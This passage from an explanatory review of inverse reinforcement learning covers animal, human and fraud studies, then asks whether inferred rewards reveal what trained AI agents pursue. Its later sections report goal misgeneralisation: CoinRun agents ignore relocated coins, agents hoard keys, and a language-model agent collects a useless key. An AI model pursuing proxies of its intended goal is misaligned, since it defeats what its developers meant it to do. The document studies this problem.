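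The average inferred reward for each step correlated with the average dopamine level at about 0.3, which was higher than for methods that infer a single number. The spread of the inferred rewards also resembled the spread of the dopamine measurements more closely than a Bayesian method's did. However, the researchers had chosen a family of lopsided distributions because they already knew that dopamine signals are lopsided, so part of the resemblance came from that choice.

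A correlation of 0.3 means that one quantity accounts for about 9% of the variation in the other. That is a modest link, though it is notable that behaviour alone revealed anything about a chemical signal. What it says about reward depends on what dopamine represents. A long line of research, which Yamaguchi and colleagues also cite, holds that dopamine reflects a reward prediction error, the difference between what the animal gets and what it expected:

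δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

This is the formula for potential shaping, with each state's value as its potential. A reward and its prediction errors therefore lead to the same behaviour, but they can look very different. For example, if an agent in the two-button world gets 10 for every step that starts in B, acts optimally and has a discount factor of 0.9, the value of B is 100 and the value of A is 90.

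| Step | Reward | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| In A, press left | 0 | −9 |
| In A, press right | 0 | 0 |
| In B, press left | 10 | −9 |
| In B, press right | 10 | 0 |

The correlation between the two columns is zero. If dopamine is a prediction error, even a correct reward might not match it at all.

A wrong reward could also match dopamine well. For an agent that follows the softmax rule, with values from the soft Bellman equation, the average prediction error of an action equals the temperature times the logarithm of its probability, which is the trivial reward that only restates the policy. If dopamine signals this error, it would be higher on common steps than on rare ones, and any quantity that tracked how common a step was would correlate with it. Correlating dopamine with the logarithm of how often each step occurs would be a useful check. If that correlation were also about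 0.3, the inferred reward would have added nothing.

The finding therefore supports a link between dopamine and the regularities in a mouse's behaviour, but it can't show that dopamine is the mouse's reward. Wu and colleagues say that the method, given its assumptions, finds one of the possible rewards compatible with the behaviour.

### Habit, exploration and learning

In all the labyrinth studies, models with changing rewards fitted the behaviour better than models with fixed rewards. But models with changing rewards are so flexible that they could fit better even if the animal's goals never changed, or if the animal had no goals.

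Habit is the simplest case. Suppose an agent in the two-button world has no goals and repeats its last press 88% of the time. A switching model can reproduce this behaviour exactly with two intentions, one that always presses left and one that always presses right, each lasting about eight presses on average. The model would predict new data as well as any model could, but it would wrongly attribute goals to the agent.

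The risk is greater when the reward can depend on the action as well as the state, as in the work of Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues. Such a reward can reproduce any policy, so each intention they inferred could be just a pattern of behaviour. For example, the "disengaged" mouse that chose at random after a failure may have wanted water just as much but paid less attention. Ke and colleagues' rewards depend only on locations, but two successive locations in a maze identify the move between them, so their model has much of the same flexibility. They point out that a standard model of behaviour is a version of theirs that copies actions instead of inferring a reward, which makes the standard model a natural benchmark.

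Sheng and colleagues' results need particular caution. With one intention, their model gave the mice's actual moves a typical probability of 42%. This rose to 52% with three intentions and 59% with six. They chose three (water, home and exploration) because they judged that the gains levelled off from four onwards and because Ke and colleagues had also used three. The network that assigns an intention to each step also receives the mouse's action at that step. If the test score uses those assignments, the model's predictions depend partly on the very actions they are meant to predict. In the two-button world, a network that labelled every left press "wants left" and every right press "wants right" would get a perfect score on an agent that pressed at random.

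Drifting rewards have a similar weakness. Ashwood and colleagues' model has no separate temperature, so halving all the weights has the same effect as doubling the noise in the mouse's choices. A mouse that became careless would therefore seem to want everything less. However, the model's rewards depend only on location, which makes it harder to fit an arbitrary habit.

Exploration is harder to rule out, because it takes up most of a mouse's time in the maze. Rosenberg and colleagues found that a mouse's choices depend on where it has just been, which helps it search efficiently. A map that gives each location a fixed reward can't represent a preference for places the mouse hasn't visited lately. The "explore" maps are therefore best read as a record of where mice go when they aren't heading for water or home. Ashwood and colleagues leave the question of why mice explore as they do to later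 work.

When an animal is learning, its preferences can seem to change even if they don't. Suppose the agent in the two-button world always values B at 2.21 more than A, but at first has no idea which button leads there. It presses right half the time. When it is 75% sure that right leads to B, it presses right 73% of the time, and when it is certain, 88%. An observer who assumes the agent always knew which button led to B will infer that B was worth no more than A at first, then 1.1 more, and finally 2.21 more. Ashwood and colleagues avoided most of this problem by leaving out roughly the first 25 runs of each mouse. The problem is more likely to affect the results from Sezener and colleagues' rats and Jha and colleagues' mice, because those studies were meant to compare rewards before and after learning, or during it.

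*Inferring learning rules during de novo task learning* takes the opposite approach. It follows 31 mice as they learn to respond correctly to what they see, and assumes that they are trying to earn the experimenter's reward from the start and that learning changes how they turn what they see into a choice. It aims to infer the rule by which each success or failure produces that change. A researcher could fit both kinds of model to the same mice and see which better predicts their later choices.

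An experiment could separate these explanations more directly. After all the thirsty mice have learned the way to the port, researchers could let some of them drink their fill just before they enter the labyrinth. If a mouse goes to the port because it wants water, it should lose interest on its first run after drinking. If it goes out of habit, it should run to the port as usual and leave the water untouched.

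## What has the method shown about people?

People will pursue a different goal if asked, whereas an experimenter has to make a mouse thirsty or let it drink to change what it wants. This makes it easier to check in people whether an inferred reward changes with the goal. Showing what the reward adds is harder, because a model fitted to people's past actions can often predict their next ones without using goals. According to Rawat and Rust, such a model can't be used to judge whether a new policy leaves people better or worse off, or to forecast the effects of a change unlike any in the records. An inferred reward can also show how much of one thing people will trade for another, such as how much extra distance a driver will accept to avoid a left turn.

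### Walking across a crowded room

Someone crossing a crowded room follows a route, avoids obstacles and heads for things she wants, all at once. A model that treated every combination of positions as a separate state would be enormous. Rothkopf and Ballard (2013), in *Modular inverse reinforcement learning for visuomotor behavior*, divided the problem into tasks and added up their values:

Q(s, a) = w₁Q₁(s, a) + w₂Q₂(s, a) + w₃Q₃(s, a)

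Here Q₁ is the value of an action to a walker who gets a reward of 1 for following the path and nothing for anything else. Q₂ and Q₃ are defined the same way for avoiding obstacles and reaching targets. A computer can work out all three in advance, which leaves only the weights to infer. The separate tasks had 363 states in total, compared with more than 1.7 million for the combined problem.

The walkers were simulated, so their true weights were known. Estimates from a single 40-metre walk of 300 steps had an average error of about 0.02, on a scale where the three weights add up to 1. Walkers with most of their weight on obstacles took very different paths from one run to the next, although their weights never changed. A model of the average path would have missed what those paths had in common.

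Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling sensory-motor decisions in natural behavior*, tried a version of this method on 25 students. Each student wore a headset and physically walked through a virtual room containing a path, 12 targets and 12 obstacles. They were told to follow the path and, in some conditions, also to avoid the obstacles, collect the targets, or both. They heard a fanfare or a buzzer when they hit an object that mattered to the task, but no money was at stake. They made four walks under each instruction, with a new layout every time. The researchers inferred rewards from three of the walks and used those rewards to predict the fourth.

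They gave each kind of object its own reward r and discount factor γ. An action that leaves the walker at distance d from an object gains rγᵈ from it. Because the objects lay at many different distances, the walks made it possible to estimate r and γ separately, as the added corridor would in the two-button world.

The inferred rewards changed with the instructions. Obstacles mattered more when the students had to avoid them, but kept some weight even when they were irrelevant, perhaps because people are used to avoiding real ones. The rewards also carried over between tasks. Zhang and colleagues took the obstacle reward from walks where students only had to avoid obstacles, the target reward from walks where they only had to collect targets, and the average of the two path rewards. After rescaling, these were 0.415, 0.177 and 0.408, close to the 0.422, 0.180 and 0.398 inferred directly from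 walks with all three tasks. A model that had only copied the students' steps in the first two conditions would have had no obvious way to predict their steps when the tasks were combined. However, this test compared average rewards, not predicted and actual walks.

By these figures, an obstacle one of the model's grid squares away (about a stride) mattered about twice as much as a target at the same distance. The influence of obstacles faded faster with distance, so at seven squares the two mattered equally.

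The researchers also measured the average angle between the predicted and actual direction of each step, which would be 90 degrees for random guesses.

| Task | Inferred rewards | Rewards fixed at 1, −1 or 0 | Standard Bayesian IRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the path | 17.9° | 17.7° | 53.9° |
| Path and obstacles | 27.4° | 27.7° | 53.4° |
| Path and targets | 27.0° | 30.0° | 59.9° |
| All three | 27.7° | 29.8° | 51.1° |

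The model in the middle column fixed the reward at 1 or −1 for anything the instructions mentioned and 0 for everything else, and inferred only the discount factors. It did almost as well as the full model, so most of the accuracy came from the instructions and from estimating how far away each kind of object starts to matter. The comparison did not include an imitation model.

Older models of walking treat targets as pulling the walker towards them and obstacles as pushing the walker away. Rothkopf and Ballard object that it is unclear what these forces are. But the formula rγᵈ also gives each object a strength and a range, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that it resembles such models. The best reason to call r a reward is that it changed when the students were given different instructions, whereas a fixed steering reflex would have stayed the same.

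### Tactics in table tennis

In *Learning Strategies in Table Tennis using Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Muelling, Boularias and colleagues (2014) looked for the smaller goals that help a good player win points. Seven people each played the same skilled opponent while cameras tracked the ball and both players' upper bodies. Only one beat him, winning 41 of 75 rallies, and the researchers treated that player as the expert.

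The researchers couldn't model how the opponent would return each ball, so they did without transition probabilities. They looked for a way to weight the features of a shot, such as where it bounced and how far that was from the opponent's racket, so that the expert had a higher total than the players who lost. The highest-scoring shots went diagonally to the opponent's backhand or landed well to one side of his racket. The expert seems to have combined the two by driving the opponent into his left corner and then playing to the other side. Two of the losing players also aimed for the backhand but didn't follow it up. The researchers list flat shots as another key element, but the expert's shots were not significantly flatter than the others' (p = 0.26 with one method and 0.73 with another).

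Muelling and colleagues tested the weights by inferring them again with one player left out and then scoring that player's shots, ignoring the reward for winning. With one of their methods, four of the five novices scored between 0.71 and 1.24 less per shot than the expert, and the skilled player who lost scored 0.33 less. The fifth novice scored 0.07 less than the expert but still lost. They suggest that this player may have chosen good shots but played them badly, or that the features left out something important. The rackets were chosen to prevent spin, which the model could not have represented.

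The researchers probably learned little from the reward that a table of shots would not have shown them. In one of their three methods, the weights are simply the difference between the expert's average features and a blend of the other players' averages. Looking three shots ahead instead of one also made little difference to the scores. With only one expert and one opponent, the study can't show whether playing to the backhand is good tactics in general or exploited that opponent's weakness. Rewards inferred from games against several opponents could help answer that.

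### The cost of a movement

A person can move the shoulder, elbow and wrist in endless ways to reach a cup. Researchers who study movement often assume that people choose the way with the lowest cost, where cost is reward with the sign reversed, and they use inverse optimal control to infer that cost. Berret, Chiovetto and colleagues (2011) note in *Evidence for Composite Cost Functions in Arm Movement Planning* that earlier work had proposed many different cost functions, most of which agreed with the experimental data.

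*An inverse optimization approach to understand human acquisition of kinematic coordination* suggests that the cost of reaching is a mixture, with mechanical energy making up 40% on average and the smoothness of the joints' motion 35%. A model that only predicted the path of the hand would not include this trade-off. The percentages are hard to interpret on their own because they depend on how the researchers put energy and smoothness on a common scale. A stronger test would be to strap a weight to people's wrists and see whether the same mixture predicts how they reach.

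The mixture may also change during a movement. Westermann, Lin and Kulić (2020), in *Inverse optimal control with time-varying objectives*, recorded people jumping from a standing start to targets at three distances. They inferred the weights from a short window sliding along the recording, so a jumper could have one set of priorities while crouching and another while landing. They report that the weights can distinguish different styles of jumping. As with the mice in the labyrinth, weights that can change at any moment will fit more behaviour, whether or not the jumper's goals change.

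### When to replace a bus engine

Rust's depot manager, Harold Zurcher, was in charge of maintaining the city buses in Madison, Wisconsin. Every month he decided whether to keep each bus's engine or replace it. In *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines* (1987), Rust used about ten years of mileage records to estimate the cost of a replacement and how quickly running costs rise as an engine ages. The estimates are in units of the temperature, so only their ratio can be interpreted until a known dollar cost sets the scale.

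That ratio depends on how far ahead Zurcher looked. Rust's main estimates assume a monthly discount factor of 0.9999 and imply that an engine with 200,000 miles on it costs more to run each month than a new one, by about 1% of the price of a replacement. If Zurcher thought only about the current month, the same records would imply a difference of about 38%. The model with the 0.9999 discount factor fitted the records better, but both models make similar predictions about when he would replace an engine.

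A patient manager and one who thinks only about the current month would respond differently to a change in the price of engines. Suppose running costs rise by c every month, a new engine costs K, and chance plays no part. A patient manager who replaces engines every T months pays an average of K/T + cT/2 a month. This is lowest when T = √(2K/c), so if the price halved, he would buy 41% more engines. A manager who thinks only about the current month replaces an engine when cT reaches K, so he would buy twice as many. A model that predicted replacements from mileage alone could fit the old records just as well, but it could not predict the effect of a new price. Rust used his model to work out how many engines Zurcher would buy at different prices. Questions like this make inferring a reward worthwhile, but the answer depends on an assumption about the manager's patience.

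### Drivers and herders

*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes and colleagues, 2024) is the study mentioned earlier that used 360 million parameters and 110 million trips. Rawat and Rust describe the inferred preferences as trade-offs between traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. They report that these preferences improved the quality of recommended routes, measured by agreement with the routes people took, by 16% for cars and 24% for two-wheelers such as scooters.

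The improvement is therefore in prediction. Unlike a list of popular routes, the reward gives every stretch of road a value, so a planner can build a route between two places that nobody in the records travelled between, or find another way when a road closes. But the reward doesn't show how much of one thing drivers would give up for another, and some of its parameters don't represent preferences. In Nottingham, the map wrongly marked a road as private because of a gate that was never closed. Drivers used the road anyway, and the model gave that stretch a large positive reward. The reward corrected an error in the map, and it would be a mistake to read it as a preference for driving through gates.

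Ermon and colleagues (2015) studied herders in East Africa, who move their animals in search of water and pasture and face frequent droughts. In *Learning Large-Scale Dynamic Discrete Choice Models of Spatio-Temporal Preferences*, they combined records of the herds' movements with satellite and survey data to infer which resources the herders valued. They wanted to inform policy by simulating how herders would respond if the climate, the water supply or the rules on access changed. They also developed a faster way to fit the economists' model and showed that it predicted movements considerably better than other approaches.

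Predicting herders' movements under existing conditions is an easier test than predicting how they would respond to a new well. A herder might avoid a distant pasture because it is too far, or because another group controls it. Both explanations fit the same tracks, but a well beside that pasture would attract the herder only if distance was the reason. The same caution applies to the simulated Danish car taxes.

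### Do people do it themselves?

All the work described so far uses IRL as a scientist's tool. Psychologists have also proposed that ordinary people do something like IRL when they watch each other. Whether they do is a separate question from whether IRL works for scientists. Rust could infer Zurcher's costs even if no one had ever reasoned that way, and people might reason that way about each other and often be wrong.

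In *Action understanding as inverse planning* (2009), Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum proposed that people infer others' goals by assuming that others act more or less efficiently and working backwards from their actions with Bayes' theorem, as in Bayesian IRL.

Suppose an observer watches a figure walk past a gap in a wall. The figure wants either the object behind the gap or another one further along, and the observer at first thinks the two equally likely. If a figure that wanted the first object would walk past the gap only 5% of the time, and one that wanted the second would do so 90% of the time, the observer should now be about 95% sure that the figure wants the second. If the wall had no gap, the observer would learn much less from the same walk.

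The researchers showed people short animations of a figure moving around a maze with three possible goals, and asked them to rate how likely each goal was. In the first experiment, the best inverse-planning model allowed the figure to change goals on the way, and had a correlation of more than 0.9 with people's average ratings. A model with one fixed goal did worse, because people quickly revised their opinion when the figure turned round. In another experiment, people watched the figure make several trips and then predicted a new one. The model that did best allowed the figure to also have a subgoal, such as stopping somewhere on the way.

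These results support the claim that people judge as if they were working backwards from a plan to its goal, but they don't show that people actually do that calculation. They also can't show that people's judgements are accurate, because the researchers drew the paths and the figure had no goals.

*Neural computations underlying inverse reinforcement learning in the human brain* (Collette and colleagues, 2017), a brain-imaging study, provides some evidence that people do more than copy each other. Participants watched other players choose between slot machines that dispensed food, but did not see what the machines delivered. Some players shared the participant's tastes in food and others did not. Copying a player with different tastes would lead a participant to the wrong machine, but working out why the player chose it would help the participant find the right one. A model of such inference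 explained participants' choices better than a model of simple imitation did. Activity in part of the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, tracked each machine's value to the player being watched rather than to the participant.

This is an unusual form of IRL because the participants knew what the players liked and had to infer what the machines paid out, much as the tennis researchers held the server's reward fixed and inferred beliefs. The study therefore shows that people can infer hidden facts about the world from someone's choices, but not that they can infer unknown tastes this way. The brain evidence is also correlational, so it can't show that this region carries out the inference.

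People may not always infer others' goals when predicting what they will do. We can predict that a pedestrian will cross when the light turns green without working out where she is going. ROTE, the system in *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025), uses a language model to write many short computer programs that could have produced someone's moves, such as "patrol the edge clockwise". It gives more weight to programs that fit the moves and uses them to predict what the person will do next.

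Ten people acted out ten such routines in a grid with coloured blocks, and 25 others watched 20 moves at a time and predicted the next five. ROTE predicted the next move as well as the human observers did, and significantly more accurately than behavioural cloning or an inverse planner that used a language model to suggest goals and beliefs. The programs kept some of their accuracy when scripted agents moved to a new layout, which weakens the argument that only a reward can transfer. However, the players were told to follow routines, which suits a method that looks for routines. On some tasks with a clear goal, such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner, the human observers still did much better.

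### Reading a fraudster

Criminals with stolen card details won't explain their methods, but every payment they attempt leaves a record. *Reconstructing Fraudulent Strategies in Online Payments via Interpretable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (He, Han and colleagues, 2026) analyses such records from the payment company Ant International, covering 26 million payments by about 1.3 million users. In the model, the state is the payments so far and whether each succeeded. An action is the next payment, including its card, device, amount and delay.

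The reward is a weighted sum of features. Some features combine an action with what happened just before it, such as changing cards but keeping the same device after a refused payment. As in maximum-entropy IRL, the algorithm raises the weight of any feature that is more common in the fraud records than in the payments it generates, then retrains its policy and repeats. A model adapted from the company's risk controls determines whether each generated payment succeeds.

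In one case, the reward highlighted a sequence in which someone rapidly tried several cards for the same amount, then tried again with a lower amount. The researchers turned this pattern into a rule and applied it to other records, where it matched 35 of 885 sequences that ended in fraud (3.95%) and 4 of 1,604 that ended in a legitimate payment (0.25%). The pattern is about 16 times as common before fraud, but the rule misses 96% of fraudulent sequences. An analyst could have found the pattern without the reward, but the reward showed where to look among millions of payments.

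The researchers also used the reconstructed policy to invent new fraudulent sequences, which they added to the training data of four fraud detectors. For comparison with imitation, they trained a behavioural-cloning model with the same design and choice of payments. They measured the share of all fraud that appeared among the 2% of payments a detector rated as riskiest. For the company's main detector, this share rose by 1.6 percentage points with sequences from IRL and fell by 0.4 points with those from imitation. IRL did better than imitation with all four detectors, but with two of them it did slightly or somewhat worse than adding no sequences. In a 30-day trial on live payments, two detectors trained with the extra sequences caught 393 more fraudulent payments, worth $9,738.

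This is good evidence that the invented sequences are useful, but not that the reward describes what fraudsters want. Part of the advantage over imitation may come from practising against simulated refusals. The fraud label also applies only to the last payment in a sequence, so the account's rightful owner may have made some of the earlier ones. Most importantly, a thief changes cards only as a way to get money while the company blocks cards one at a time. If the company began to block the whole device after a refusal, the inferred reward would still favour trying another card on the same device, but a thief who understood the new rule would change devices.

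## Can it show what a trained agent is pursuing?

Engineers know which reward they used to train an AI system, whereas nobody can look up the reward of a mouse or a fraudster. But an AI system may end up pursuing something other than its training reward. Training reinforces whatever behaviour earned the reward, including behaviour aimed at something else that always accompanied the reward during training.

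### The coin at the end of the level

In goal misgeneralisation, an agent remains capable in a new environment but seems to pursue a different goal from the one it was rewarded for. The standard example comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022). The researchers trained neural networks to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of each level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers later put the coin in random places, the agents still dodged obstacles well, but they generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level.

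An agent that runs to the right will hit some coins by accident. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) measured how often this happens. In 50,000 new levels, a trained agent got the coin 59.13% of the time, and a program that always moved right got it 55.50% of the time. The small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters.

Suppose an observer applied IRL to the training levels, starting with two rewards he thought equally plausible, one for touching the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end. In every level the agent earns both at the same moment, so both make each recorded action equally probable. After a million levels, his posterior is still 50% for each. Langosco and colleagues compare this to the ambiguity that Amin and Singh studied in IRL. The ambiguity also affects the training algorithm, because the training levels don't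 favour either goal. The outcome therefore depends on which is easier for the network to learn. When just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins, the agents went for the coin far more often.

The agents might also have been heading for the wall. To test this, the researchers let the character pass through it. The agent reached the wall 114 times and carried on to the right every time. Yet the critic, the part of the same network that estimates the value of each situation during training, gave its highest values to positions just in front of the wall. Anyone who inferred the agent's goal from the critic would have predicted its behaviour wrongly.

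In another game, the agent earned a reward for opening chests, each of which used up a key. Keys were scarce during training. When the researchers made them plentiful, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chests, although it needed only half of them. It had apparently learned to pursue keys, which were only a means to its reward.

Armstrong and colleagues also tried to remove the ambiguity. Their company's proprietary algorithm used unrewarded images from levels with random coins to produce two candidate rewards, one for each explanation. A person then compared two pictures and chose the intended reward. An agent trained further on that reward got the coin 71.70% of the time. That one binary choice supplied the information missing from the training levels, but it concerned what the engineers wanted, so the method can correct an agent without showing what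 an existing agent is pursuing.

### Goals left over from earlier training

Developers usually train current AI systems in several stages, each with its own objective. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied what remains of earlier objectives after later training. They trained agents to find an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze, such as a black diamond, and then trained most of them to find a different object. They placed each of these 108 agents in mazes with two objects, using 276 different pairs, and recorded over 100 runs which object it reached first.

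They gave each object a score and assumed the softmax rule. Scores fitted to three-quarters of the pairs correctly predicted, for 89.73% of the remaining pairs, which object an agent would choose more often, compared with 50% for guessing. This is close to IRL, with the score as the reward for reaching an object. The agents' choices were notably consistent, given that they had never had to choose between most of these objects in training.

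Shape usually influenced the choices more than colour did. Features of the first goal kept their value after the second stage, even when the second goal didn't share them. If the two goals shared a feature, its value grew, and the second goal's new feature gained less than it otherwise would have.

Brown and Young explain these patterns with a simple model. An object's value is the sum of the values of its features, and training on an object raises those values until the object reaches a fixed target. Suppose the target is 10 and all features learn equally fast. Training on a black diamond gives 5 to "black" and 5 to "diamond". If the next goal is a red diamond, it is already worth 5, so training adds only 2.5 each to "red" and "diamond". The red diamond is now worth 10, but the black diamond is worth 12.5. In this simplified version, the agent prefers its earlier goal, and a test with only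 red diamonds would not reveal this preference.

In the full model, agents can learn features at different speeds, and the features can affect one another. With 57 fitted parameters, it described 298 agents, including some trained with distracting objects in the maze. A version fitted only to agents trained in one stage predicted those trained in two. However, a version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well. All the agents had the same kind of network, and the researchers trained only one agent for each sequence of goals. The training history is therefore a good source of candidate goals, but an analyst still has to test them on choices that did not arise in training.

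### Does any goal predict the agent?

Few researchers have run IRL on a trained agent to recover its objective, though some work uses the same tools for other purposes. *A Context Engineering Framework for Improving Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) describes a form of IRL for records of language-model agents at work. A language model can judge these records and rank them from worse to better, and the algorithm looks for a reward that gives higher totals to the higher-ranked ones. This reward reflects the judge's preferences, so it is useful for improving the agents but doesn't explain what they were pursuing.

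A more basic question is whether any reward predicts an agent's behaviour. Langosco and colleagues generated paths through a grid and compared two explanations for each: an agent heading for some square, or a "device" following a fixed rule with no goal. When a path led reliably to the place where the goal used to be, the method gave a probability of over 99.9% that the path came from an agent. When a path got stuck after the starting point changed, the probability was 7%.

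MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turned maximum-entropy IRL into a score, maximum-entropy goal-directedness (MEG). For a candidate reward U,

MEG(U) = max_β E[ Σ ( log π_β(a | s) − log(1/k) ) ]

Here π_β is the softmax policy for U, β is one divided by the temperature, k is the number of actions, and the sum runs over the agent's decisions. The score measures how much better the reward predicts the agent's actions than random guessing. Because β is chosen to give the best fit, the score can be used for agents of any skill. An analyst with no particular reward in mind takes the highest score over a set of rewards.

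In the paper's example, a mouse can go towards a piece of cheese or away from it, and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best-fitting softmax policy also chooses the cheese 80% of the time, so the average log-probability of the mouse's choices is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing gives log 0.5 = −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions, and one that moved at random would score 0.

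The agent in the two-button world, which presses right 88% of the time, scores 0.33 per press for a reward in state B. It gets the same score for a reward in A, because β can be negative, so the measure counts consistent avoidance as well as pursuit. An agent that presses right out of habit also scores 0.33. If the analyst swaps the wires in half the trials and computes one score for all of them, an agent that pursues B still scores 0.33, but the habitual one scores 0 because it now reaches B half the time.

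MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG on a small grid with a cliff and a wind that blew the agent towards it. The score fell as they made the agent's moves more random. They then kept the agents optimal and widened the rewarded area from one square to four. The score for the true reward fell, since a larger target is easier to reach by accident. The score for the best-fitting reward stayed high, because the agents went to the nearest rewarded squares, as if only those were rewarded. The reward that best predicted their behaviour was therefore narrower than the true one.

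The score also depends on what the reward can be defined over. If this includes the agent's own actions, every agent that always does the same thing in the same state gets the maximum score, just as a reward equal to the logarithm of the choice probabilities fits any policy. For this reason, MacDermott and colleagues think it would be uninformative to measure how goal-directed a language model is with respect to the text it writes.

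Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that such a score can measure an objective property. If a maze contains no cheese, wandering at random is as good a way to look for cheese as any other. MEG gives this behaviour a score of 0, but they object that 0 is also the highest score any behaviour could get in that maze. The objection is much weaker if the score measures evidence for a goal, as MacDermott and colleagues intend, because behaviour in a maze without cheese can't provide evidence that the agent is looking for cheese.

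Their objection about how finely to describe a goal is harder to answer. A mouse that heads for cheese may want this piece, any cheese or just an end to its hunger. An experimenter could offer other food, but there will always be finer distinctions she hasn't tested. Rajcic and Søgaard also consider two mice competing for the same cheese. Each mouse's best move depends on what the other will do, and the work needed to find it can grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions. They conclude that a score describes how well a chosen model fits a system, but they accept that the score can still be useful.

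*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) makes a similar argument with a broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20°C. One can say that its goal is 20°C. If each setting leads to a different temperature, MEG gives this thermostat the maximum score, even when the reward refers only to the temperature of the room. An analyst who describes the thermostat as having this goal can predict the room's temperature just as well. The description would mislead her only if she expected the thermostat to find another way to reach 20°C after someone opened a window.

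### A language model in a maze

IRL's assumptions are harder to satisfy for agents built from language models than for small game-playing networks. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) list the conditions an observer would need to identify such an agent's goal from its behaviour. The agent must see everything relevant, act optimally for its goal and carry that goal over perfectly to new environments, and the observer must be free to design those environments. They consider this set of conditions unlikely to hold for language models.

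Their experiments with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b illustrate the difficulty. The model saw a maze as text and moved one square at a time towards a goal. It chose fewer optimal moves in larger mazes and in those with more walls. An observer who assumed the same temperature for every maze might conclude that the model cared less about the goal in the hard ones, when it was only worse at finding the way. Rajcic and Søgaard describe a remedy by Everitt and colleagues, who first measure what an agent can do and then how much of that ability it uses on the task.

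In mazes where the model had to fetch a key to open a door, 98.7% of its moves were optimal. Arghal and colleagues then removed the door and left the key, which was now useless. The model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves went towards the key. When two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it, the model picked up the key 67.3% of the time. From this behaviour, IRL would infer a positive reward for the key. The model may have acquired a goal of collecting keys, like the agent that hoarded them, or it may have wrongly believed that the key might be needed. Its moves alone don't distinguish these explanations.

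Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, tried to estimate the model's beliefs and values separately. They used the same language model and a 9 × 9 maze with a key and a door. At each step the model saw the current maze and whether it held the key, but not its earlier moves. It wrote out its reasoning and then chose up, down, left or right. They recorded 200 runs containing 3,194 decisions. They also made the model choose without reasoning.

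In this maze, an action a in state s always leads to the same next state, T(s, a). The researchers gave each state a value g and assumed the softmax rule at a temperature of 1:

π(a | s) = exp g(T(s, a)) / Σ_b exp g(T(s, b))

This method is called one-step IRL because it compares only the states that immediately follow each action. As with the worms' values, a high g for a square doesn't mean that reaching it is the model's goal. The method also uses more than behaviour, because g is a weighted sum of the model's activations, the numbers its network computes internally. The weights are chosen to make the recorded actions as probable as possible.

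On states left out of the fit, g predicted 29.2% of the model's actions before reasoning and 45.2% after it. Guessing randomly among the four actions would give 25%. Before reasoning, the model chose some actions much more often than others, so always guessing the most common action might be right at least as often as g was. Okcu and colleagues warn against comparing the two figures directly for this reason. The 45.2% is well above random guessing, but the inferred values still got most actions wrong.

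The goal in the model's instructions is a natural benchmark for the inferred values. Okcu and colleagues interrupted the reasoning behind 1,276 decisions at many points and forced the model to choose. In 76.7% of these cases it chose a move on a shortest route. This isn't directly comparable with the 45.2%, partly because more than one move can lie on a shortest route. But together with the 98.7% that Arghal and colleagues found, it suggests that assuming the model wanted to reach the goal would predict its moves better than the inferred values did.

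As a control, the researchers fitted the same kind of model to the moves of a route-planning program. In a separate maze with four rooms, it reproduced the program's moves with 96.0% accuracy, compared with 45.4% for the language model's moves. The activations therefore contained enough information to work out good routes, but the method was much less accurate when it used them to reproduce the language model's moves.

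### Splitting a mistake in two

Okcu and colleagues then asked how much value each action lost, according to the model's inferred values. They trained small classifiers, called probes, to read from the model's activations its position, whether it had the key, and whether the door was open. The probes gave a probability for each possible state. An action's expected regret is the value it loses, on average over those states, compared with the best action in each one. This regret is the sum of the belief-action gap, which is the loss compared with the best single action given the uncertainty, and the value of information, which is what the model could gain by learning its true state before choosing.

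For example, suppose the probes give a 60% chance that the model is on a square where going left is worth 1 and going right is worth 0, and a 40% chance that it is on a square where the values are reversed. Left is worth 0.6 on average and right is worth 0.4. If the model knew which square it was on, it could always get 1. If it goes right, its expected regret is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, made up of a belief-action gap of 0.2 (0.6 − 0.4) and a value of information of 0.4 (1 − 0.6).

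| Average over 3,194 decisions | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Expected regret | 0.681 | 0.582 |
| Belief-action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of information | 0.214 | 0.314 |

After reasoning, the model's actions fitted its estimated beliefs and values better, although the estimated beliefs had become vaguer. The probes identified the model's exact square in 34.8% of cases before reasoning and 13.1% after. Okcu and colleagues conclude that the better fit didn't come from a clearer idea of where the model was.

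The value of information may reflect the probes more than the model, which was given the whole maze. In a comparison of 15 states, the model correctly answered every question about which neighbouring squares were blocked, while the probes made mistakes. In three cases the model walked into a wall even though it could correctly report that the wall was there. Part of the fall in the belief-action gap could also come from a change in the fitted values, because the researchers fitted one set to the choices made before reasoning and another to those made after it.

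Another experiment raises a problem for IRL in general. The researchers gave the model the maze from one decision and part of the reasoning from another, then made it choose an action. On average, it gave the action that belonged to the reasoning a probability of about 60% to 67%, and the action that belonged to the maze only 13% to 17%. Adding one sentence in favour of the model's second choice usually made it switch. Standard IRL assumes that choices depend on the state, which here meant position, key and door. The reasoning text evidently belongs in the state too, but including it would make the number of possible states astronomically large.

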